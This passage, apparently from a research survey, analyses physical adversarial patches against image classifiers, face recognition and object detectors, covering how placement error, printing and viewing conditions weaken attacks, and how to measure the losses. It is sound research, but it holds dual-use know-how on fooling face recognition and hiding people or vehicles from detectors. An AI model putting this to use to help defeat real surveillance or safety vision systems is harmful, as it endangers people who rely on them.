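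Even if a patch works at random positions on average, its success on any one image can depend heavily on where it is placed. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, digitally pasted ready-made patches into ImageNet photographs at positions two pixels apart and tested them on ResNet-50. They counted any wrong label as a success. A patch designed to produce the label "plate", covering 5% of the image, succeeded on 39% of images when placed at random, but 84% of images had at least one position where it worked. For an "electric guitar" patch of the same size, the figures were 32% and 94%.

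The second figure in each pair favors the attacker, since trying thousands of positions gives a borderline image many chances to be misclassified. Even a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, caused an error in at least one position for about 70% of images. Kimhi and colleagues did not repeat the search with an ordinary picture in place of the patch, so some of these errors may come from covering an important detail rather than from the patch's adversarial pattern.

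### Shifts and rotations on faces

Wei, Guo and colleagues measured how much a small placement error weakens an attack. They chose the patch's position and pattern together for each face, without access to the attacked model's internals, and then moved or rotated the finished patch digitally. The patch measured 25 × 30 pixels, and an attack counted as successful if the model named the wrong person.

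| Change | Farthest any part of the patch moves | Success on FaceNet | Success on ArcFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 pixels | 96.65% | 72.09% |
| Shift of 2 pixels | 2.0 pixels | 96.65% | 71.36% |
| Shift of 3 pixels | 3.0 pixels | 90.59% | 56.91% |
| Shift of 5 pixels | 5.0 pixels | 79.24% | 53.11% |
| Rotation of 5° | 1.7 pixels | 93.12% | 63.85% |
| Rotation of 15° | 5.1 pixels | 83.21% | 53.20% |

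The second column makes the shifts and rotations comparable. When the patch turns by an angle θ, a point at distance r from its centre moves by 2r·sin(θ/2). The corners of this patch are 19.5 pixels from its centre.

A shift of two pixels, about 7% of the patch's width, barely weakened the patch. A shift of five pixels, or 17% of the width, reduced its effect by 17 percentage points on FaceNet and 19 on ArcFace50. If the printed patch were 5 centimetres wide, these shifts would be about 3 and 8 millimetres. A person can place a sticker on a face to within 8 millimetres, but placing it to within 3 millimetres takes some care.

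On ArcFace50, turning the patch by 5 degrees weakened its effect more than shifting it by two pixels, although the rotation moved every part of it less than two pixels. This may be because a digital rotation mixes neighbouring pixel values, which blurs fine detail, whereas a shift by whole pixels copies the values exactly. Attaching a printed sticker at an angle doesn't involve this mixing, so the digital test may exaggerate the harm from a small rotation.

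The drop on ArcFace50 is also uneven. Moving the patch from two pixels to three caused a 14-point drop, but moving it two pixels further caused a further drop of only 4. It is hard to tell from a single set of results whether there is a real threshold near two pixels.

When computing the patches they would print, the researchers also reduced each pattern to half its resolution and enlarged it again. This removes detail one pixel wide, which they expected to help if the patch was a few pixels out of place. The printed patches made FaceNet name the wrong person in every frame filmed from the front. Attaching them by hand was evidently accurate enough for that model, though the researchers started from attacks that had already succeeded digitally and did not deliberately misplace the prints.

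### Shifts on pedestrians

Wei and colleagues applied similar shifts to the white insulating shapes in their visible-infrared study, again in digital tests on YOLOv3. The success rate fell from 73.33% to 64.17% after a three-pixel shift and to 55.00% after a five-pixel shift, so the larger shift removed a quarter of the successes.

Each shape began as a circle 30 pixels across. If the finished shape is about as wide, the shifts are 10% and 17% of its width. On a shape 20 centimetres across, they would be 2 and 3.3 centimetres, or about 4% and 7% of the width of a 45-centimetre-wide torso.

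The losses are close to those on faces for shifts of the same relative size, even though the tasks differ and these patches have no printed pattern to misalign. Moving a plain shape still changes which parts of the body it covers.

In a physical test, the researchers cut the shapes out with scissors and fixed them to a person with Velcro. The detectors for the ordinary camera and the heat camera both missed the wearer in 73.5% of frames filmed from the front. This suggests that the attack can still work when the shapes are carefully attached by hand, but the researchers did not record how far the shapes were from their intended positions.

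### Choosing a spot with room for error

An attacker can reduce the risk from misplacement by choosing a position whose neighbours also work. In earlier work with decorative stickers, Wei and colleagues found that successful positions on a face are clustered in regions. A sticker near the middle of such a region should still work if it is placed slightly off target, but one at the edge may not.

Luo and Xu (2019), in *Region-Wise Attack*, apply this idea to plain coloured blocks on traffic signs. They consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to attach a perturbation exactly where the computation put it. Their program therefore moves the block by m pixels in each of eight directions and tests it again. It selects the distance m and direction d that maximise

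(number of images in X on which the moved block succeeds) / |X|,

where X is a set of photographs of the sign.

The formula finds the nearby position with the highest success rate, which is not always the one that best tolerates a placement error. Suppose six neighbouring positions in a row have success rates of 20%, 95%, 30%, 80%, 85% and 80%. The formula selects the second. If the block is equally likely to land on the target, one position before it or one position after it, the expected success rate is (20 + 95 + 30)/3, or 48%, when the target is the second position and 82% when it is the fifth. Averaging over the likely errors would therefore select the fifth.

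Luo and Xu combined this adjustment with another that prepares the block for different photographs. On a 50 speed limit sign, the two together raised the targeted success rate from 63.0% to 87.3% on blurred photographs and from 63.4% to 87.7% on photographs with altered contrast. They don't report success rates for blocks attached in the wrong place, so these gains are weak evidence of tolerance to misplacement.

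### Stickers on traffic signs

Eykholt and colleagues also found that position affects how well stickers work on road signs. To find the best areas, they first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised the sum of the absolute changes, which favours a few large changes over many small ones. The remaining changes marked the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. The researchers then computed the stickers for those areas.

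Their computation allowed for many views of the sign, but it moved the stickers and the sign together. It therefore accounted for changes in camera angle but not for someone attaching the stickers a little too far to the left.

In tests with printed stickers on a stop sign, stickers shaped like abstract art made a classifier give the chosen label from all 15 combinations of distance and angle, while stickers shaped like graffiti did so from only ten. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that "region mismatches" may explain the weaker result, by which they probably mean that the attached stickers did not quite match the computed areas.

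Misplacement alone can't easily explain the pattern of failures. Viewed from straight ahead, the graffiti stickers failed at 1.5 metres but worked at every distance from 3 to 12 metres. Since the researchers cropped each photograph to the sign, a misplaced sticker would be off by the same fraction of the crop at every distance. Blurring at greater distances might hide a small mismatch, but the graffiti design may also have been weaker at close range.

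In a separate test, Eykholt and colleagues varied the sign's position in the picture by replacing their careful crops with partly random ones that still contained most of the sign. The targeted success rate of the abstract-art stickers fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on another. The stickers had not moved on the sign, so even a perfectly attached patch can become less effective when the software crops the picture differently.

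*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which describes the fluorescent-ink attack *ITPATCH*, compares positions across small digital images of traffic signs. Perturbations near the centre of the image worked best because the sign was there, and those near the image's edges, which are often background, did worse. The edge of the sign itself is still part of the object, however, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate of almost 80% for printed patches placed along it, against a classifier whose internals the attacker knew. Those tests used whole signs printed on A4 paper with the patches already in place, so nobody had to attach them.

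None of these traffic-sign studies reports a measured tolerance in centimetres, but image resolution offers a rough guide. The stop sign used by Eykholt and colleagues was 76 centimetres wide. If it filled an image 64 pixels wide, the input size of Luo and Xu's classifier, each pixel would cover about 1.2 centimetres. A placement error of a few millimetres would then shift the sticker by less than half a pixel. In a larger input, the same error would span more pixels.

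### On the object or beside it

Position also changes how a patch works, because a patch placed on an object hides some of the evidence for the correct label as well as adding its own pattern. Suppose that a classifier gives "banana" a score of 8 and "toaster" a score of 3, and that a patch raises the toaster score by 4, to 7. The classifier still chooses "banana" if the patch is beside the banana, but it chooses "toaster" if the patch covers enough of the banana to lower the banana score to 6.

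Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation model to place the "plate" patch over the area most likely to contain an object. On four ordinary classifiers, this raised the success rate by 6 or 7 percentage points over random placement. The comparison didn't include an ordinary patch in the same places, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding the object.

Woo and Lee tested an aerial car detector with a patch on the car's roof, three strips around the car, and two strips on either side of it. The control in each position was a random pattern of the same size. With no patch, the detector's mAP was 56.22%.

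| Position | Objectness reduction, random pattern | Objectness reduction, computed pattern | mAP, random pattern | mAP, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 29.06% | 72.59% | 20.01% | 5.98% |
| Around the car | 20.65% | 85.51% | 27.28% | 7.46% |
| On both sides | 15.66% | 67.43% | 39.65% | 10.85% |

A random pattern on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, 72% of the reduction from the computed pattern there. On the two strips beside the car, a random pattern achieved only 37% of the computed pattern's reduction. Much of the roof patch's effect therefore seems to come from hiding the car, while the effect of the strips depends more on their pattern.

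Patches beside the car can affect the detector because it also uses the surrounding road and shadows when it scores a car. The strips around the car reduced objectness the most, and Woo and Lee call them the most effective arrangement in the digital tests. However, the roof patch was slightly stronger when measured by mAP.

The printed designs ranked in the opposite order from the digital ones by how much they reduced objectness. Woo and Lee take their physical results from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which also tested the same designs digitally. The most direct comparison measures the reduction in objectness for two parked cars in sunlight on the same street.

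| Position | Digital test | Printed, grey car | Printed, white car |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 71.2% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Around the car | 81.4% | 57.1% | 25.2% |

The roof patch lost none of its effect when printed, while the strips lost about a third of theirs with the grey car and more than two thirds with the white one. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, whereas small errors in laying out the strips change their position relative to it. The strips were only 20 centimetres wide, so parking the car 10 centimetres off-centre would shift it by half a strip's width.

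Du and colleagues had prepared both designs for some placement error by randomly rotating the patches by up to 20 degrees and varying their size. They do not list sideways shifts among these changes, which fits Woo and Lee's explanation. But nobody measured how far the strips were from their intended positions or moved them on purpose.

Differences between cars and scenes may matter just as much. In a car park, the roof patch reduced the white car's objectness by only 25.4%, almost the same reduction as the strips achieved on the street. The results from two cars show that the best digital position can do worse in print, but they do not show that placement error was the cause.

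The result may not carry over to image classifiers, because a detector has to connect strips on the road with a particular car, while a classifier gives one label to the whole image. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker worked when placed beside the banana and did not have to line up with it.

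## How much is lost in all, and can the loss be traced to one step?

A physical patch usually has more than one fault at once. In a single photograph, its colours may be dull, its size slightly wrong and its position a little off. The digital-to-physical gap measures only the combined effect of these faults, so it can't show which step was responsible. On image classifiers, the gap has ranged from almost nothing to most of the attack's effect.

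### Altered images in print

Kurakin and colleagues ran the most systematic tests of a classifier on printed images, although their attacks faintly altered whole images instead of adding patches. For each attack method and strength, they printed 102 randomly chosen images, both unaltered and altered. They photographed the sheets by hand in ordinary indoor light and used Inception-v3 to classify the cropped photographs.

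Printing and photography also made the classifier mislabel some unaltered images, so the "extra errors" below are the accuracy on unaltered images minus the accuracy on altered ones. In these trials, the alterations changed no colour value by more than 16 levels out of 255.

| Attack method | Extra errors, digital | Extra errors, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the correct label | 49.0 points | 43.4 points | 12.5% |
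| Many steps away from the correct label | 53.0 points | 23.9 points | 40.4% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 78.4 points | 11.1 points | 72.2% |

The method with the largest effect in digital tests had the smallest effect when printed. Xu and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared a digital attack with one computed through a real printer, so a high digital success rate is weak evidence of a high success rate in print.

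Overall accuracy can also hide losses in an attack's effect, as it did with the one-step method. The classifier labelled 36.3% of the altered images correctly on the computer and 36.4% in photographs. But it correctly labelled photographs of one in eight of the images it had mislabelled on the computer, and about as many other images went from correct to incorrect.

Fainter attacks lost more of their effect. When colour values could change by only two levels, the one-step method's destruction rate rose from 12.5% to 61.1%. With a limit of four levels, the method that aimed for the least likely label lost almost all its effect in print. The classifier got 75.8% of the altered printed images right, compared with 76.8% of the unaltered ones. A bold patch should be less fragile, but measuring the difference would require tests on patches.

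### Printed patches on classifiers

Pintor, Angioni and Sotgiu (2023) provide the broadest comparison of digital and printed patches on classifiers. They computed ten patches against three ImageNet classifiers at once and pasted them into ImageNet photographs. They also printed the patches and photographed each one on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, in three positions and rotations per object, for 90 photographs. They tested 15 classifiers, including the six below. They had used the first three to compute the patches.

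| Classifier | Target label, digital | Target label, printed | Accuracy lost, digital | Accuracy lost, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.6% | 10.0% | 44.9 points | 21.1 points |
| ResNet18 | 43.1% | 23.3% | 40.8 points | 28.9 points |
| SqueezeNet | 61.0% | 34.4% | 48.6 points | 23.4 points |
| GoogLeNet | 9.0% | 6.7% | 22.8 points | 11.1 points |
| MobileNet | 1.7% | 2.2% | 19.6 points | 44.5 points |
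| Inception v3 | 10.6% | 15.6% | 28.4 points | 58.9 points |

On the three classifiers used to compute the patches, the patches produced the target label in an average of 43.2% of digital images and 22.6% of photographs. The printed patches therefore succeeded about half as often as the digital ones. On the three other classifiers, targeted success was low in both tests, and the differences amount to only a few photographs.

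In the last two columns, the printed patches reduced the accuracy of MobileNet and Inception v3 about twice as much as the digital ones did, but printing is unlikely to have made the patches stronger. The printed test used three objects instead of thousands of varied photographs, and a patch stuck to a lemon can hide much of the lemon. Pintor and colleagues compared their digital patches with random patterns but report no such control for the prints, so the extra errors could come from covering the objects.

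The classifiers also had trouble recognising the objects even without a patch. AlexNet recognised them only 32% of the time, which left few photographs on which an attack could succeed.

*Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) reports a test on 75 pairs of photographs of outdoor traffic signs. Each pair shows a sign with and without a printed patch. The classifier got 67 of the clean photographs right but only 34 of the patched ones. So between 33 and 41 of the 67 changed from right to wrong, an attack success rate of 49% to 61%. A second set of patches, computed to produce the label "pole", did so in 26 of 75 photographs. The printed patches worked, but these figures don't show how much of their effect was lost.

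A phone app demonstration by Kurakin and colleagues is weaker evidence still, because they did not measure a success rate. The image-recognition app labelled a printed picture of a washing machine correctly when it was unaltered and incorrectly when it was altered.

### Patches that help the classifier

The same method can produce a patch that makes an object easier to recognise. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) tested printed patches of this kind, which were computed to allow for random positions, sizes and rotations but not for colour errors. The researchers printed the patches on an inexpensive inkjet printer at 250% scale and taped each one to the top of a matching object. They photographed every object from 18 camera positions, with and without its patch, and ran the photographs through the ImageNet classifier ResNet-18.

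| Object | Correct without the patch | Correct with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 4 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Toy warplane | 12 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

Overall, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although the racing car accounts for just over half of the improvement. The gain is hard to explain by the patch covering part of the object, since hiding part of a coffee pot should make it harder to recognise. The pattern's effect is harder to isolate in tests of harmful patches, where the pattern and the covering both make errors more likely.

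However, it is easier for a patch to help a classifier than to mislead it, because a helpful patch adds to the evidence the object already provides, while a harmful one has to overcome that evidence. The test also didn't check whether an ordinary printed picture of each object would have helped. It shows that a pattern can still be useful after being printed on a cheap printer and photographed with a phone, even without any preparation for ink, but it doesn't measure what share of the effect remains.

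### Why the total doesn't reveal the cause

The total loss can be much larger on object detectors. Biton and colleagues found that mean detection confidence fell from 0.97 without a patch to 0.66 with digital patches, but only to 0.90 with printed ones. The printed patches therefore produced 23% of the reduction that the digital patches did.

The missing 77% could have many causes, because between the two measurements the patch was printed, attached, lit unevenly and photographed. Pintor and colleagues suggest that poor printing, or lighting that changed the colours in the photographs, may explain their own results, but their test can't separate these two causes either.

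Some comparisons also change something unrelated to the physical world. Brown and colleagues tried their toaster sticker on a phone app whose model they had not tested digitally, so the weak result could reflect the model as well as the print. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) found in digital tests that changing the model alone can destroy a patch's effect.

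Researchers placed digital patches in the corner of each image and measured how well the detector YOLOv2 found people who did not touch the patch. One patch lowered average precision from 76.13% to 59.47%. With the same patch and a version of YOLOv2 that had different parameters, average precision was 75.55%. Changing the parameters therefore removed 97% of the patch's effect, without any printing.

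The choice of measure can have an equally large effect. Another patch in the same study lowered average precision to 10.56% when the researchers counted the false objects that YOLOv2 detected on the patch, but only to 74.36% when they left those out. If a digital test counts such detections and a printed test ignores them, most of the patch's effect will seem to have disappeared.

Viewing angle can also make it hard to tell which step caused a loss. In simulated aerial images, Shrestha and colleagues found that the same printable patch had a success rate of 0.289 on SegFormer-B0 within 10 degrees of straight down, 0.074 at 30 to 40 degrees, and zero beyond 60 degrees. If someone tests a file from directly above and photographs the print from the side, they could easily blame the printer for a loss caused by the angle.

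### Controls of the same size

Comparisons with ordinary designs of the same size show that little of some attacks' success comes from the computed pattern. In simulation against the detector FCOS, one of Shrestha and colleagues' patches had a success rate of 0.053 and an ordinary design had a rate of 0.049, so the computed pattern accounted for less than a tenth of the patch's success. Across their four detectors and two patches, the ordinary design's success rate was between about a third and nine tenths of the adversarial patch's.

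A control can also reveal an effect that the raw result hides. On simulated box trucks, SegFormer-B0 often missed much of the plain white body, and almost anything placed on the roof helped it. A grey square improved its outline of the truck in 96% of images, and an ordinary design did so in 98%. The average overlap between the predicted and true outlines rose by 0.128 with the adversarial patch, which on its own would suggest that the patch helped the model. The overlap rose by 0.153 with the ordinary design, so the patch did a little harm by comparison.

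In their digital tests on classifiers, Wang and Wang start each patch from an ordinary picture and count an attack as successful only if the finished patch fools the classifier and the original picture does not. This control excludes images on which covering alone would have caused an error.

None of these controls separates printing from placement or photography, because they remove only the effect of covering.

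### Changing one step at a time

Tracing the loss to a cause requires tests that differ in only one step. Researchers have tried several ways of getting closer to this.

| Design | What it removes or holds constant | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Paired photographs | Scene, viewpoint and light | Printing, attachment and camera |
| Patch shown on a screen | Ink and paper | Screen colours, lighting and camera |
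| Patch shown by a projector | Printing and attachment | Projector, surface and camera |
| Rendered scene | Viewpoint and position | Ink and material, unless modelled |
| Scan of the print, pasted digitally | Scene, position and camera | Printer and scanner |

Comparing photographs with and without a patch isolates the patch's effect only if the photographs otherwise match. For the traffic signs, the researchers took the clean and patched photographs at the same time of day but on different days, so clouds or a small change in camera position could account for some differences. Shrestha and colleagues took the two photographs in each pair seconds apart from a single position, so the lighting and exposure were almost the same. But even a perfectly matched pair compares a printed patch with no patch, rather than with a digital one.

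Bagley and colleagues showed their superpixel patches on a screen in front of cardboard figures instead of printing them. A screen makes it easy to change the pattern without moving anything, and every pattern passes through the same camera. But it also gives off its own light and can show colours that ink can't. If a patch worked on a screen but failed on paper, the printing or the material would be the likely cause, provided the two versions had the same size, position and brightness.

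Biton and colleagues projected patterns onto a surface with a projector and computed the patch from what the camera recorded. This lets an attacker adapt the pattern to the surface, the room and the camera without printing each version. However, a projector can only add light, so it can't make a surface darker, and a pattern that works when projected may not work when printed.

Rendering gives the tester exact control over position and viewpoint. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison, replacing the flat overlay with a three-dimensional scene removed about nine tenths of the difference between simulated and photographed results. A tester who used only the flat overlay might have attributed that difference to printing.

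REAP, a 2023 benchmark for patches on road signs, renders digital patches onto photographs of real signs and adjusts them to fit each sign. Among the rendering steps it compares, lighting and placement had the greatest influence. Since REAP contains no printed patches, it can't show whether either matters more than ink.

The simulation of a step can also be inaccurate. Schack and colleagues found that their patch worked much less well under a real coloured lamp than under the best digital imitation of it they could find. If a study estimated the loss from lighting digitally and attributed the rest to the printer, an error like this would make the printer's effect look much larger than it is.

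A flat scan of the printed patch would isolate the effect of printing more directly. Suppose a classifier gives the target label in 80% of photographs when the tester pastes in the original file, and in 72% with a scan of the print pasted in at the same size and position. Printing and scanning together account for the loss of 8 percentage points. If the real patch then succeeds in 54% of matching photographs, the further loss of 18 points comes from attachment, lighting and the camera. A colour chart scanned on the same machine would show how much of the 8-point loss might come from the scanner.

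Shrestha and colleagues added constraints to the computation of the patch one by one. They started with unrestricted pixels, then limited fine detail, penalised noise, restricted the colours, and finally kept the patch close to an ordinary design. For a decal 1.2 metres wide, the success rate on SegFormer-B0 fell from 0.042 with no constraints to 0.001 with all of them.

The differences between neighbouring levels could in principle show how much each constraint lowers the patch's success rate. The researchers report only the two ends of the series, because their runs for the middle levels were too short to be reliable. The unrestricted patch also succeeded so rarely that there was very little loss to divide among the four constraints.

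### When a printed patch never succeeds

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal and tested it on the detector RetinaNet. They attached it to the cargo beds of two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, under three kinds of lighting. They kept the camera close so that the models looked the same size as full-sized vehicles seen from a drone. In 21 pairs, the equivalent drone altitude was within the range of their simulations. RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph in those pairs, with or without the decal.

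Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 21, the limit is 0.133. Any success rate below that is reasonably compatible with the result, including the 0.121 that the researchers found in simulation for views from almost directly above. If the printed patch worked exactly as well as the simulated one, 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time, so the test does not show that printing weakened the patch.

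| Independent attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.632 |
| 7 | 0.348 |
| 21 | 0.133 |
| 24 | 0.117 |
| 90 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.030 |

By this formula, three more failures would have brought the limit below 0.121. But the 21 pairs came from seven camera poses, and photographs from one pose are likely to succeed or fail together. If each pose counts as a single attempt, the limit is 0.348. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a proper test would need about 100 pairs, in which 12 successes would be expected at the simulated rate.

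The one success came from outside the main test. Three pairs were too close to match the simulated altitudes, and RetinaNet found the clean vehicle in two of them. In one of these two, the decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence from 0.570 to 0.356, below the detection threshold of 0.5. The researchers excluded this pair because of its distance, not its result. Including the two pairs with detected clean vehicles would give one success in 23 and raise the upper limit on the success rate to about 0.19.

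Changes in confidence are a more sensitive measure than a count of successes, but they didn't settle the matter either. The decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence by an average of 0.024 over the 21 pairs, but almost all of that came from one pose, where the average drop was 0.150. Without that pose, the average drop was 0.003.

The planned test of a segmentation model failed for a different reason. The model outlined the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs, compared with 1,800 of 2,534 simulated images, so Shrestha and colleagues reported no success rate. They suggest that the model vehicles were too large in the frame or looked too different from the simulated ones. Checking the clean photographs before the session would have revealed the problem.

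They list three possible sources for any real gap between the simulation and the print: how the simulator handles light and materials, the printer and its material, and the difference between a model vehicle and a real one. They consider a gap plausible because two other groups, one of them Woo and Lee, also found weaker effects in print, but they judge the samples in all three studies too small to measure it.

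Results that show a classifier resisting printed patches need the same caution. In the tests by Pintor and colleagues, one of the 15 classifiers, trained on far more data than usual, correctly labelled all 90 photographs with the printed patches in view. Treating the photographs as independent gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.033 on its error rate. But the photographs show only three objects, and counting each object as a single attempt raises the limit to 0.632.

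### Do the losses multiply?

Suppose that four changes, such as duller colours, a smaller size, a bend and a slight misplacement, would each leave a patch with 85% of its successes. If they act independently, the patch keeps

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52,

or 52%. Four losses that each look tolerable would together remove almost half of the patch's effect.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some images are easy to attack and a patch may keep working on them however it is changed. The patch keeps 85% of its successes if all four changes cause failures on the same difficult 15% of images, but 40% if each change causes failures on a different 15%.

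Even 40% isn't a guaranteed minimum, because several changes can together make an attack fail even if none of them would alone. Suppose a patch gives the target label a 10-point lead over the correct label, and each of four changes reduces that lead by 3. Any one change leaves a lead of 7, so testing the changes separately would show no loss. All four together put the target label 2 points behind, and the attack fails.

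The failure in this example can't be traced to any one change. The attack survives any three of the changes, so whichever is added last appears to be responsible. Every method that adds steps one at a time has this problem, including the comparison of a file, a scan and a photograph.

Losses can also overlap. If the ink has already blurred the finest detail, a camera that can't record that detail does no further harm. Multiplying the two separate losses would then count the same damage twice.

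The destruction rate gives an exact way to combine steps in order. Let d₁ be the share of successes that the first step destroys, and d₂ the share of the remaining successes that the second step destroys. The share that survives both is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂),

as long as the second step doesn't make any of the lost attacks work again. The difficulty is that d₂ has to come from patches that have already been through the first step. A test of misplacement on fresh patches gives the right value for a faded patch only if fading makes no difference to how much misplacement matters.

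The total loss doesn't show how much was lost at each step. Pintor and colleagues' printed patches kept about 52% of their targeted success on the three classifiers used to compute them. Four independent steps that each keep 85% would give that result, but so would one step that keeps 90% and another that keeps 58%, or a single step that loses almost half.

Published tests mostly change either one condition at a time or all of them at once. Kurakin and colleagues measured destruction rates separately for brightness, contrast, blur, noise and compression, and for the whole process of printing and photography, but not for pairs of changes. *Unadversarial Examples* reports that digital patches covering 5% of an image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of image corruption, each applied separately.

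Labarbarie and colleagues also tested two changes separately. Their patch kept about 25% of its effect on people elsewhere in the image when they moved it from the top left to the bottom right, and about 3% when they changed the network's parameters. If the two losses were independent, the patch would keep less than 1% of its effect under both changes, but they did not test the two together. They argue that no published attack had yet met all the realistic conditions at once, including changes of colour and geometry and limited knowledge of the model.

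A direct test of whether fading and misplacement reduce a patch's success independently needs four versions of the same patch: unchanged, faded, misplaced, and both faded and misplaced. Suppose the first three succeed 80%, 60% and 60% of the time. Fading and misplacement each leave three quarters of the successes, so if their effects are independent, the fourth version should succeed 45% of the time. A result of 60% would mean that the two losses overlap completely, and 20% would mean that they make each other worse.

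No patch study appears to have reported such a comparison with printed patches, perhaps partly because it takes so many photographs. When success rates are near 50%, clearly detecting a 10-point departure from the prediction takes roughly 400 independent photographs of each of the four versions, or 1,600 in all. Pintor and colleagues used 90 photographs in their printed tests, and Shrestha and colleagues used 24 pairs.
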